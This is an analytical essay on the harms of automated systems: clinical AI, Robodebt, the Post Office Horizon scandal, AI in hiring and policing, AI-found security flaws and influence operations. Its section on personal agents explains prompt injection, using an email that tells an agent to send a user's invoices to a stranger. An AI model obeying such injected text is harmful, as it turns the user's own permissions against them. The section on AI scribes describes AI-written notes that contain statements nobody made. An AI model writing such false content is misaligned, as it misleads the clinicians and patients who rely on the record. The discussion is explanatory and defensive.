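### Errors of fit in clinical AI

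Hospitals now use AI to predict which patients will get worse, suggest diagnoses and draft medical notes. These tools often use the same records as the older software, so they can miss the same information. An AI summary based on the ordering system in Koppel's hospital would have left out the antibiotic reminder, because the reminder existed only on paper.

Prediction tools can perform worse in use than in development even if nobody changes them. Suppose a tool detects 80% of patients who are about to deteriorate and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. At the hospital where its developers tested it, 20 in every 1,000 patients deteriorate. The tool raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is right. At another hospital, only 10 in 1,000 deteriorate. The same tool raises 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about one in 13 is right. Staff at the second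 hospital have more reason to ignore the alarms, although the tool distinguishes between the two groups of patients equally well at both hospitals.

Local habits can also reduce that ability. If a model learned from a hospital where nurses record doses at once, it may treat a missing entry as a missed dose. On a ward where nurses catch up at the end of the shift, the same gap means only that they are busy. A developer who tests the tool on old records from the first hospital would not discover this problem. Workarounds also change what the data mean in ways the records don't show.

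The timing of a diagnostic tool's suggestions also matters. A suggestion that arrives after the doctor has decided has the same weakness as the late allergy warnings. One that arrives earlier may lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, as happened in the study of diagnostic aids that Sutton and colleagues cite. Accuracy on test cases is therefore weak evidence that patients will benefit.

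Rieskamp and colleagues argue that the older research already explains much of this. They reviewed 91 studies of AI in organisations, not specifically in hospitals, and matched the problems to seven conditions that Bostrom and Heinen had blamed in 1977 for the failure of computer systems. The match shows that AI projects often neglect the people who will use the system, but it is weak evidence that the older research anticipated these problems. The conditions describe designers' general assumptions and practices, so a great many failures would fit at least one.

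Koppel's 22 risks are far more specific. They date from 2005, and the antibiotic gap has a causal step that an observer could recognise in another system. To meet the third condition of the anticipation test, somebody would have to trace an error in a hospital that uses AI to the same step, such as a tool missing a fact because staff keep it somewhere else. A fall in a tool's accuracy is not enough, because it may come from a different mix of patients rather than from how people work. Errors of fit should recur wherever AI depends on the same divided records and hurried staff.

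### When the record contains something nobody said

AI note-taking software listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. This removes much of the typing and clicking that led to data-entry errors in older systems. But a language model can write something that neither the doctor nor the patient said, such as that the patient has no allergies.

A misplaced click can be just as easy to miss when it happens, but it often leaves something that looks out of place. If a doctor selects the wrong patient, a heart drug may turn up in the record of a child with a broken arm, and a pharmacist may question it. An invented sentence, like a false statement in a well-written AI report, usually looks normal because the model produces wording that is likely in a note of that kind. A colleague who reads the note a month later is even less likely than the doctor to notice the error, because they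 were not in the room.

Ash, Berg and Coiera's two groups of errors still help to show where the harm occurs, since a false sentence enters the record in one consultation and misleads other staff who rely on it. In the older cases, though, information was in the wrong place, came too late or went to the wrong person, and an investigator could usually trace the error to something a person had entered or overlooked. An invented allergy history doesn't come from anything a person entered or overlooked, and better screens or a shared database would not prevent it. To catch it, a doctor has to compare the note with a recording or their memory of the conversation.

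## Automated decisions about people and why institutions defend them

*Algorithmic decision-making* is the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about people. When a hospital's ordering system endangered patients, doctors and nurses were there to see it, and the hospital gained nothing from the errors. But an agency that uses software to bill, reject or accuse members of the public may never meet the people it misjudges, and its mistakes may even bring in money. In the best-documented cases, the original errors were simple, but it is harder to explain why the institutions kept defending their systems for years.

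### Destructive systems and early warnings

*Socially self-destructing Systems* (Land and Baskerville, 2004) describes an electronic briefing system at a naval headquarters. The system did not accommodate the informal way the commander's deputies shared information with each other, and parts of the organisation gradually began to break down. Land and Baskerville thought the system might have destroyed the whole structure if it had stayed in use.

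Helga Drummond's *The Icarus Paradox* (2008) describes a company that automated its insurance claims. Simple claims went through faster, so the early results looked good. But the software could not handle complicated ones, and managers had cut human oversight so far that clerks found it hard to check their own work. Customers became dissatisfied and profits fell.

A *socially destructive system*, as the term is used here, does far more harm than good to the people around it and can eventually ruin the organisation that owns it, even though it may run exactly as its programmers planned. One explanation is the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle of *requisite variety* (1958), under which a system can control a situation only if it has enough different responses for the states the situation can take. For example, an insurer whose software recognises three kinds of claim will mishandle a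 fourth unless a clerk can step in.

As companies collected more data about individuals, researchers in the field turned their attention to the people being judged. Newell and Marabelli (2015), in *Strategic opportunities (and challenges) of algorithmic decision-making*, warned that businesses were profiling customers who often did not know who used their data or with what consequences. They asked their colleagues to study three tensions, which are too broad for a manager to know what to check: privacy against security, control against freedom, and dependence against independence.

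*The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems* (Marabelli, Newell and Handunge, 2021) was much more precise about discrimination in hiring. If a company trains a model on records of its past hires, and its managers discriminated, the model can learn to prefer the same kinds of applicant. Even the people who build such models find them hard to interpret, so the company may not notice the bias, and it will struggle to defend itself if a rejected applicant sues. Marabelli and colleagues cite a 2016 article by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst for this explanation, which originated outside information systems research.

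### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The most detailed case of a destructive system comes from Centrelink, the agency that pays Australia's welfare benefits. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and four colleagues reconstructed it from public documents, and the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* summarises their findings.

Australians on unemployment benefits tell Centrelink what they earn each fortnight, and their benefit shrinks as their earnings rise. People who underreport their earnings may be overpaid. For years Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's to look for overpayments. When the records differed, a caseworker checked the information and contacted the person or the employer. Caseworkers handled about 20,000 cases a year this way.

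In July 2016, after a pilot that began in early 2015, the department removed caseworkers from the process. Software now compared the records, estimated the overpayment and sent the letter. The department expected about 783,000 interventions in the first year, almost 40 times as many as before. The scheme's official name was the Online Compliance Intervention, but Australians called it Robodebt.

The tax office recorded income by the year and Centrelink recorded it by the fortnight, so the two sets of records could not be compared directly. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the system spread a person's taxed income evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

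Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, with no income. They report this truthfully. The tax office has a total of A$26,000, which comes to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the rules cut the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. (This rule is only an illustration.)

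| Period | Real income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Apparent overpayment per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none, as no benefit was paid |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 |

For each benefit fortnight, the software has counted A$1,000 of income that the person did not earn, so they appear to owe 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 when they owe nothing.

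The mistake is assuming that the person earned the same amount all year; the tax office's total and the division are both correct. The assumption does no harm for people with a steady wage, but it fails for casual and seasonal workers, who are also the people most likely to move on and off benefits. Averaging could also make a real overpayment look too small. Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked the department whether it had modelled how often each error would occur, and it had not.

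A caseworker could have resolved the example above with one phone call. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, which could mean finding old bank statements or asking a former employer for payslips it might no longer have. Centrelink, unlike the recipient, had the legal power to demand such records. The early letters left out the helpline number and the option to ask for more time, and the website did not make clear that the figure was an average. If people did not answer in time, Centrelink took the money out of their benefits or passed the debt to a collection agency. A Senate committee found that some people paid debts they did not believe they owed because challenging them was too difficult or stressful.

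According to the Federal Court, the government used averaging to unlawfully claim debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Many told the court of hardship, anxiety and shame at being treated as cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that, she said, he did not owe.

### Why the scheme lasted more than three years

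The Robodebt researchers use four mechanisms to explain how the scheme unfolded. They call the earliest *directing change with limited vision*. The government had promised voters a crackdown on welfare fraud and expected to recover A$2.3 billion. Officials focused on that aim and paid little attention to anything else. Their risk management plan listed only one risk, a shortage of resources. Centrelink staff who raised concerns during the design said managers had ignored them. The government's Digital Transformation Agency, which advised other departments on technology, said it had been "locked out" and would have objected very early to comparing datasets that did not match.

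These priorities limited what people inside the system could do, which the researchers call *limiting sociotechnical agency*. Before 2016, Centrelink used averaging only when it could get no better information. The crude rule did limited damage as long as caseworkers made most of the decisions. Once the department removed them, no one checked for bad estimates before the letters went out. Some employees learned of the scheme from television. The department also told staff to send callers to the website, even when staff could have solved the problem over the phone, and did not let them correct many of the errors they found. In Ashby's terms, the agency had given up most of its variety.

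The scheme's defenders then had to explain away the complaints. Under the heading *dismissing destructive consequences*, the researchers describe *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, partly to avoid admitting a mistake. In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, said, "The system is working and we will continue with that system." The department insisted that its letters were not debt letters. When individuals appealed to a tribunal, it ruled for them, and Centrelink accepted each ruling without applying it to anyone else. Between 2017 and 2019 the department improved the letters and the website and sent some complex cases to staff, but it kept the averaging and still made recipients prove their innocence.

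The department's figures also seemed to support it. By the end of 2018 it was reporting about A$865 million in savings from its income-matching measures. A false debt paid out of fear raised this figure as much as a real one. Some of the letters that produced savings also produced complaints, but only the savings counted towards the target.

Outside pressure ended the scheme, through the mechanism the researchers call *generating a societal response*. Campaigners used the hashtag #NotMyDebt to help people challenge their debts, and lawyers eventually brought test cases and a class action. This took a long time because community legal centres had too few staff to meet demand and the official inquiries had largely not addressed the scheme's legal basis. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the public was heavily criticising the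 scheme by the end of 2016. In November 2019 the government suspended its central functions, about a week before a court declared the debt calculation unlawful.

These findings come from a single case, and each of the four mechanisms has precedents in earlier research. The researchers did not interview ministers or senior managers, so they inferred "limited vision" from what those people said and did in public. That evidence makes it hard to tell whether an official could not see a problem or preferred not to.

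### What officials knew

In 2021 the judge who approved a settlement of the class action took the more charitable view that there was little evidence ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The judge wrote that it should have been obvious to them that many people on benefits do not earn a constant income, but that in a choice between a conspiracy and a "stuff-up" one should usually choose the stuff-up. The government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunding what it had collected.

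That view became harder to hold in July 2023, when an inquiry with stronger powers reported. This was a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the commission also found that people had known from the beginning that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law.

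The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 NACC (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. One had intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the submission for the Cabinet's decision. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

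Neither finding means that anybody wanted to send out false debts, but both fit poorly with a theory that attributes harm to limited vision. Better information may help leaders who fail to see a problem, but when an official withholds or distorts that information, somebody else needs direct access to the documents. Robodebt seems to have involved both problems. Ciriello and colleagues' complaint about the word "unintended" has some force here, because although the harm was probably never the aim, after 2017 nobody in charge could reasonably call it unforeseen.

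The new evidence also reopened the settlement. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that the 2021 agreement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, including attempts by officials to mislead investigators. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, slightly more than the scheme was supposed to recover.

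Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that where the government automates decisions, it should publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, explain the process in plain language, and give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. A less prominent recommendation was that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal questions and bring them to senior officials. This might have done more to stop Robodebt early, because Centrelink had been losing such cases one at a time and each loss changed only one person's debt.

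### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's Post Office went further than Centrelink and prosecuted people. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches, and the Post Office treated them as liable for the shortfalls Horizon showed. Many used their savings to cover money that had never gone missing. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, won convictions against more than 900 people for offences such as theft and false accounting.

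In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* in 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, although the Post Office kept up the fiction that its data were always accurate. He also considered it a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what Horizon showed.

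The Post Office could believe in Horizon partly because the system was usually right. But as with the hospital alarms, a system can be right about most cases and still wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 1,000. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause 60 real ones, two thirds of all the shortfalls are false, even though 99.9% of the balances are free of software errors.

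Subpostmasters were badly placed to make the argument. Each saw only one branch, and the helpline told some of them that nobody else was having the problem. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held much of that evidence. As with Robodebt, the accused had to disprove a calculation they could not inspect. Each conviction then looked like further proof that Horizon could be trusted, even when the person had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison.

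### Bad news that people do not report or do not hear

In both cases somebody inside the organisation knew about the trouble. Information systems researchers had already been studying this situation, mainly in software projects that ran late or failed. They distinguish between employees who keep quiet (the *mum effect*) and managers who ignore or overrule a warning (the *deaf effect*).

Smith and Keil's *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* (2003) describes the decision to report a problem as a series of judgements. An employee who notices a problem must first decide that it is serious enough to report, and then that reporting it is their own responsibility. They then weigh up whether to speak, and fear for their career may still stop them. On a large project, many people can therefore know about a fault and assume that somebody else has reported it.

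The main problem with Robodebt seems to have been that those in charge ignored warnings, not that employees stayed silent. Employees complained while the scheme was being designed, their union put the complaints in writing, and a Senate committee called for the scheme's suspension in 2017. A confidential hotline may help when employees don't speak up, but here it would only have added another warning to those the minister already had. An organisation that ignores warnings needs someone outside the chain of command who can stop the system.

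Research on the deaf effect suggests why some warnings are given so little weight. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), a laboratory experiment by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, found that decision-makers paid more attention to a warning if its source was credible. When software accuses people, the accused have the best evidence that it is wrong, but the accusation has already made them less credible. A benefit recipient who disputes a debt seems to be trying to keep the money, and a subpostmaster who blames the computer seems to be covering up a theft. Laboratory decisions about an imaginary project are very different from decisions made in a minister's office, so this is an extrapolation, but it fits what happened to both groups.

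Institutions find it harder to heed warnings about a project once they have spent money on it. Keil, Tan and colleagues ran matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore for *A Cross-Cultural Study on Escalation of Commitment Behavior in Software Projects* (2000). In all three countries, people were more willing to continue a troubled project when more of its budget had been spent. For Centrelink and the Post Office, errors also became harder to admit with every debt collected and every conviction won, because each might have to be reversed. Warnings were therefore easiest to accept at the beginning, when there was the least evidence for them.

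### Hiring, welfare and policing with AI

Robodebt and Horizon followed rules that programmers had written. Many newer systems learn from data, as Marabelli and colleagues described for hiring. The first large legal test of such a system in recruitment is under way in the United States. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says more than 100 employers rejected him claims that Workday's screening software disadvantages older applicants, among others. The company denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim as a group, but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

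*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair system for checking welfare applications. The city trained a model on its past investigations to predict which applications needed a closer look. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference had largely gone. When they tried the model on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned the project.

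In Amsterdam, the second bias ran in a different direction from the first, which complicates the theory that a model simply copies past prejudice. The city also did not defend its system. It had decided beforehand what it would measure, and it ran a pilot that the system could fail. It had also not yet collected any money on the model's advice, which must have made it easier to stop.

In policing, an automated suggestion can bias the evidence used to check it. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested a man that April for a sexual offence. Officers had run a grainy surveillance image through facial-recognition software, which returned his photograph as a possible match. The victim then picked him out of a set of photographs, although she had originally described somebody about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. Data from his phone placed him miles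 away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The police department says it never arrests anyone on a software match alone. That may be true, but the victim's choice was not independent confirmation of the match. The software had searched a large collection of photographs for a face like the offender's, so it was likely to find someone a witness could mistake for him. Automation bias may explain why officers did not give more weight to the man's height, though the press account doesn't show what they were thinking.

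Narayanan (2025) argues in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* that discrimination is too narrow a lens for such harms, and that researchers can learn little about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistical properties. He argues that they should examine a system within the organisation and the politics around it. Robodebt supports this, because an auditor could have compared its error rates for men and women, found them equal, and missed that the debts had no legal basis. But Amsterdam found its problem by comparing error rates between groups, so the statistics are useful as part of a wider examination.

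### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious allegation of this kind concerns the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

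Without those findings, nobody outside the military can say what part AI played. An old entry in a target database could have led to the same strike without AI. More than 1,000 targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds, which would leave little time for checking if the same few people approved them all. But many officers may have worked in parallel, and they may have reviewed some targets weeks before. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Horizon and Robodebt are reasons to ask how long that human had to decide and what would have happened to anyone who objected.

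### Simple arithmetic and learned models

The research on Robodebt meets the first two conditions of the anticipation test because it appeared before ChatGPT and identifies a causal step. An institution removes the people who could correct a crude decision rule, makes the affected person prove the error, and counts the proceeds as success. None of the AI cases above clearly meets the third condition. The New York arrest involved a failure to weigh contrary evidence, but the department did not profit from its mistakes. Amsterdam stopped before the step could occur, and the facts about Minab are still in dispute. Research on unheeded warnings is also early and specific, but the reports of ignored warnings at Minab remain unconfirmed.

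The account of discrimination in hiring also meets the first two conditions. Amsterdam's first model seems to have gone wrong in roughly the way that account describes. However, this happened in development, before anyone had used the model on a real application, and the bias in the pilot had a different source. *Mobley v. Workday* may eventually provide evidence from a deployed system, if the case reaches the question of how the software ranks people.

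Robodebt used no machine learning. Anyone could have done its calculation by hand, but people couldn't see how it worked because the letters were poor and the department was evasive. Publishing the rules, as the Royal Commission recommends, would have let any competent reader spot the averaging within minutes. A learned model can be hard to explain even for an agency that wants to be open about it. The same reader would learn almost nothing from a large model's internal values, so experts would need to test the model on many cases.

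Robodebt's simplicity also helped its victims in court. The same faulty step had produced hundreds of thousands of debts, so all of them became invalid once the government admitted that the step had no legal basis. A learned model may reject one applicant for a gap in employment and another for an unusual combination of qualifications, with no single rule that a court could strike down. An institution defending such a model could treat every successful appeal as an isolated mistake, much as Centrelink did, and would be harder to prove wrong.

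## Exposure and misuse through connected systems

Connecting a system to others lets strangers misuse it, sometimes from another country, whereas Robodebt and Horizon harmed people without outsiders being involved. *Ubiquitous IT and Digital Vulnerabilities* (Ransbotham, Fichman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a special issue of *Information Systems Research* on harms of this kind, which grew out of a call for papers on the dark side of IT. It defines *digital vulnerability* as susceptibility to harm from the use of digital technology. The harm may come from the technology itself (as with technostress), from someone else's carelessness (as when a company leaks its customers' data), or from a deliberate attack.

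### Four mechanisms

Ransbotham and colleagues name four mechanisms that make people and organisations more vulnerable as IT spreads. Each one also produces benefits, so it is hard to remove the harm without losing the benefits.

| Mechanism | Benefits | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: systems record more about people, organisations and objects | better-suited products, more open institutions | lost privacy, identity theft, stolen trade secrets |
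| Cloaking: people can hide who they are and what they are doing | private communication, freer expression | harassment, impersonation, fraud |
| Interconnection: more people, devices and organisations have links to each other | collaboration, political organising | more parties that can harm each other |
| Cost: copying and distributing become almost free | more people can invent and publish | more people can defraud, harass or attack |

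One paper in the special issue examined how more than 13,000 active Facebook users behaved after December 2009, when Facebook gave users finer control over who could see each post. They wrote more wall posts and sent fewer private messages, so better privacy controls apparently led people to share more. They were not necessarily more exposed overall, because they could now limit a wall post to a few friends.

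A survey of 1,002 adults about cloaking found that people who felt more anonymous online were more inclined to bully others. The effect was indirect, in that anonymity influenced what people learned about bullying from those around them, which encouraged them to bully.

Connected systems also bring constant alerts. In a brain-scanning experiment, people were more likely to disregard a security warning, and showed less neural activity, when the warning competed with another task. Better timing reduced the problem, which suggests that hospitals with too many alerts should consider their timing as well as their number.

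Fake reviews are the clearest example of misuse that costs little. A study of 2.3 million reviews of 4,709 hotels found that as few as 50 fake reviews could make a hotel significantly less visible in a site's rankings. The average hotel in the data had about 490 reviews, and anyone can create dummy accounts for almost nothing.

Ransbotham and colleagues use the hotel study to illustrate several of their mechanisms, and in a closing table they apply all four to every topic they recommend for research, from online harassment to economic inequality. A framework that fits so many topics predicts little by itself. Their claim that harmful innovations often outpace countermeasures is more specific and could turn out to be wrong. They name AI as an area where vulnerabilities may spread faster than people can understand or counter them.

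### How employees react to security measures

Attackers often get in through employees, so employers set security rules and check whether people follow them, but both measures can backfire. In *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) surveyed 539 employees about *security-related stress*, which comes from rules that are burdensome, complex or ambiguous. Employees under more of this stress were more willing to excuse breaking the rules, and therefore more likely to break them.

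In an interview for UDaily's *Cybersecurity and stress* (2014), D'Arcy gave the example of password sharing, which an employee may justify as less serious than stealing company information or blame on an unreasonable policy. D'Arcy recommended plainly written policies, regular training and giving employees a say in the rules.

D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues (2018), in *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, confirmed the result among 150 employees of a Canadian academic institution. They measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, and called for more rigorous studies of how stress, excuses and violations are related. Rules about which documents employees may give to a chatbot would be a good subject for such a study. The theory predicts that employees will find reasons to ignore these rules if they are long and vague.

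Many employers also test their staff with simulated *phishing*, sending fake messages that imitate the ones criminals use to obtain passwords or money. Employees who fall for them often face consequences, according to CREST's *Phishing your staff*. In *An Empirical Investigation of The Unintended Consequences of Vulnerability Assessments*, Pienta, Thatcher and colleagues (2024) studied how employees see such tests. They worked with one organisation's security unit and used hypothetical scenarios, interviews and a survey. Fake phishing and email scanning often made employees feel betrayed by the unit and more inclined to avoid, abandon or sabotage security measures.

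A security team depends on employees to report suspicious messages, so a test that loses their trust could do more harm than good. The finding came too late to count as anticipation, although Pienta, Thatcher and colleagues had presented an earlier version of the idea in *Information Systems Betrayal*, a 2018 conference paper.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

AI has made it much easier to find security flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks the public register of such flaws. Its monthly figures total about 47,800 for 2025 and 100,900 for 2026 up to 21 November. October 2026 had 17,004, about four times as many as January.

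AI is only part of the reason for the surge in recorded security flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing their backlogs and to open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. The security firm VulnCheck still credits AI with most of the surge, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

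A higher count is not bad news in itself, because developers can fix a flaw only after somebody finds it. The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better guide to harm. In the VulnCheck report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%. There were 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 recorded, down from 2.7 in late 2023, and Clubic reports that the share was still near 1.4% in November.

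But a steady share of a growing total means that attackers exploit more flaws. At 1.4%, the roughly 66,000 flaws recorded between July and 21 November would imply about 920 exploited flaws, nearly twice as many as in the first half of the year. Attackers are also getting faster. For exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026.

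Google's narrower count, which Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, includes 141 flaws that became public and were exploited between January and August 2026. The count for all of 2025 was 127, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers who quickly turn high-risk flaws into working attacks. They think AI may be helping attackers work out which flaw a software update was meant to fix.

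In one of Google's examples, an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days after the flaw was announced, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within seven days five more were. Customers needed the announcement to know what to repair, but attackers could also use it to find the flaw. An organisation that took a month to make the repair would have been exposed to the first group for almost four weeks. The US cybersecurity agency's guidance now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

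Garrity argues that AI currently helps defenders more than attackers. Of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. However, the list consists mostly of flaws that researchers chose to disclose. It would omit any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

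Finding flaws has also become easier much faster than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Someone still has to write each fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

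Ransbotham and colleagues wrote that falling costs help good innovations spread as well as harmful ones, and they hoped that software would learn to detect online abuse. But they did not explain what decides whether attackers or defenders gain more. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this depends largely on how quickly organisations can make and install repairs. Their prediction about attackers looks right so far, although the third condition of the anticipation test is only partly met because Google described AI's role cautiously. The stronger claim, that harmful innovations often win, remains open.

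### Influence campaigns behind false names

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign whose operators used ChatGPT. The Russians ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they controlled it through an invented person and recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers themselves produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things.

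The Iranian campaign used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) similarly reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI examined, those that placed false stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

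AI makes it easy to write a thousand comments, but not to get people to read them. The more successful operators borrowed credibility from real newspapers and researchers, which took more effort. This limits the argument that AI makes attacks easier, because when one part of an attack takes almost no effort, another part may still hold it back.

These findings may underestimate how well such campaigns work, because OpenAI can examine only the campaigns it catches, and it is least likely to catch the best-hidden ones. On the other hand, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and they had a reason to exaggerate their success.

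The fake journalists closely fit the cloaking mechanism, since readers who knew who was behind the articles would have had good reason to distrust them. Ransbotham and colleagues described in 2016 how dummy accounts can make fringe ideas look legitimate. This passes the anticipation test, but it was an easy prediction because governments were already paying people to do much the same thing by hand, in the state-sponsored "troll farms" that the paper also mentions.

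### Personal agents

A *personal agent* is an AI agent that acts for one user through accounts the user connects to it, such as email, a calendar and a means of payment. To book a trip, the agent may need to read an emailed invitation, check the user's calendar and pay for the ticket. It brings together information that used to be spread across several companies, so anyone who breaks into it may learn more than they could from any one account.

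An agent with access to a user's accounts also exposes other people. A friend who mentions an illness in an email has not agreed to let an agent read it, and so is a usee in Clarke and Davison's sense. The Facebook study also suggests that giving users detailed control over what an agent may see may make them feel safe enough to connect accounts they would otherwise have kept separate.

Attackers have begun to exploit the connections between AI products and other systems. Garrity reports 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, intruders collected login details, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and tried to move to other computers. This fits the interconnection mechanism well, because a weakness in one product gave attackers a way to reach others.

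An attacker may not need to break into anything, though. An ordinary email program displays a message without obeying it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the messages it reads in the same form, as text, and nothing in that form reliably separates an order from material to be read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a sentence telling the agent to send copies of the user's invoices to a stranger. The agent may treat the sentence as part of its task. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. Developers train models to resist it, but training makes the mistake less likely without ruling it out. (An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker, which is a different failure.)

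Such an attack is dangerous when the agent reads text that strangers can write, has access to something valuable, and can send information or money elsewhere. Removing any one of these conditions prevents much of the harm but also makes the agent less useful.

None of the four mechanisms explains why an agent would obey a stranger's message. Interconnection explains only why the message can reach the agent and why the damage can spread. Ransbotham and colleagues come closest when they write that the "allegiance" of internet-connected industrial devices "may be fickle", because attackers can conscript them, as they did in a 2016 attack on the internet company Dyn. But those attackers had to take control of the devices first, and then used them against somebody else. A misdirected agent still runs as its developers built it, and it uses permissions its owner gave it to act against that owner.

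Phishing is a better precedent, since it also works by sending a persuasive message to someone who has legitimate access. Ransbotham and colleagues mention it as an example of how easy it has become to look trustworthy. They had in mind a person who is deceived, but an agent may follow an instruction without being mistaken about who sent it. The scale also differs, because a message that misdirects one agent may work on every other copy of the same model, although the developer can also correct all the copies at once.

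A common precaution is to have the agent ask its owner before it pays for anything or sends a file. But an owner who gets 30 of these requests a day may develop the same alert fatigue as hospital doctors. The brain-scanning study suggests holding non-urgent requests until the owner has finished what they are doing. A developer could test this by mixing a few harmless fake attacks into the requests and counting how many the owner refuses.

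## Monitoring, targets and the gaming of measures

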